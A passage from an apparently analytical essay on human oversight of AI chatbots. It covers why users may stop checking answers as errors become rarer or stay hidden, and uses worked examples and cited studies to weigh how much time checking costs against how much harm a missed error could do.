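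The design could also wrongly teach pupils that a chatbot with clear instructions can be trusted, because the rewriting stopped once a pupil's instructions were good enough. After a series of hallucinations, one pupil added a rule telling the chatbot to double-check its information, and reported that this "helped a lot". The rule may have improved the answers, but it left the checking to the chatbot.

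### Failures that stay hidden

In AutoCAMS, users soon discover a false diagnosis because the repair fails. Chatbot users may discover a false answer only weeks later, if at all, and by then they may no longer connect it with the chatbot. People who don't check therefore miss many of the failures that might have persuaded them to start checking.

Suppose 4% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and checking a wrong answer always reveals the error. Two people each receive 200 answers, 8 of them wrong. The first checks half of the answers and finds about four errors. The second checks one in twenty and will probably find none. If both count every unchecked answer as correct, the counting formula used earlier gives the first an estimated error rate of 2.5% and the second 0.5%. Both estimates are too low, but the second person's lower estimate gives them less reason to check the next answer, so the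 gap between the estimates could grow.

As models improve, people discover errors less often. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that earlier models had answered badly, but current models got most of them right, so the researchers wrote five of the six questions themselves. In the example, the person who checks one answer in twenty finds an error about once every 500 answers. If the error rate fell to 1%, they would find one about every 2,000 answers, or every 200 days if they asked ten questions a day.

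Checking less may be sensible if the tool has really improved and a mistake would do little harm. It is more dangerous when a single unnoticed error could do serious harm, because the user may not encounter a harmless error first.

### Many tasks and changing models

AFIRA does one narrow job, whereas a chatbot may find references, summarise documents and write code for the same person. If failures raise checking mainly for the function that failed, as in AutoCAMS, someone who has caught a false reference may still accept summaries without checking them. Similarly, some of the people Ryser and colleagues surveyed said they always verified the output but admitted relying uncritically on summaries.

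The model behind a chatbot can also change between uses. Old failures and old successes may then be poor evidence about the current version, so it can be reasonable to give both less weight. Someone who stopped checking after months of correct answers may be relying on the record of a model that the company has since replaced.

Checking can also take far longer than the single click that opens a reading in AutoCAMS. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) observed ten biologists using Claude Science, an AI agent that writes and runs analysis code, on their own tissue images. All ten inspected images to assess its work, and four opened a separate image viewer. One of them took 24 minutes from the first failed attempt to get a working view.

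If every check took 24 minutes and caught any error, and one result in 20 were wrong, checking would save time only if an unnoticed error wasted more than eight hours. A failure that doubled the person's estimate of the error rate would lower that threshold to four hours. It would therefore change the decision only for errors that would waste between four and eight hours. A viewer that shortened the check to 12 minutes would have the same effect.
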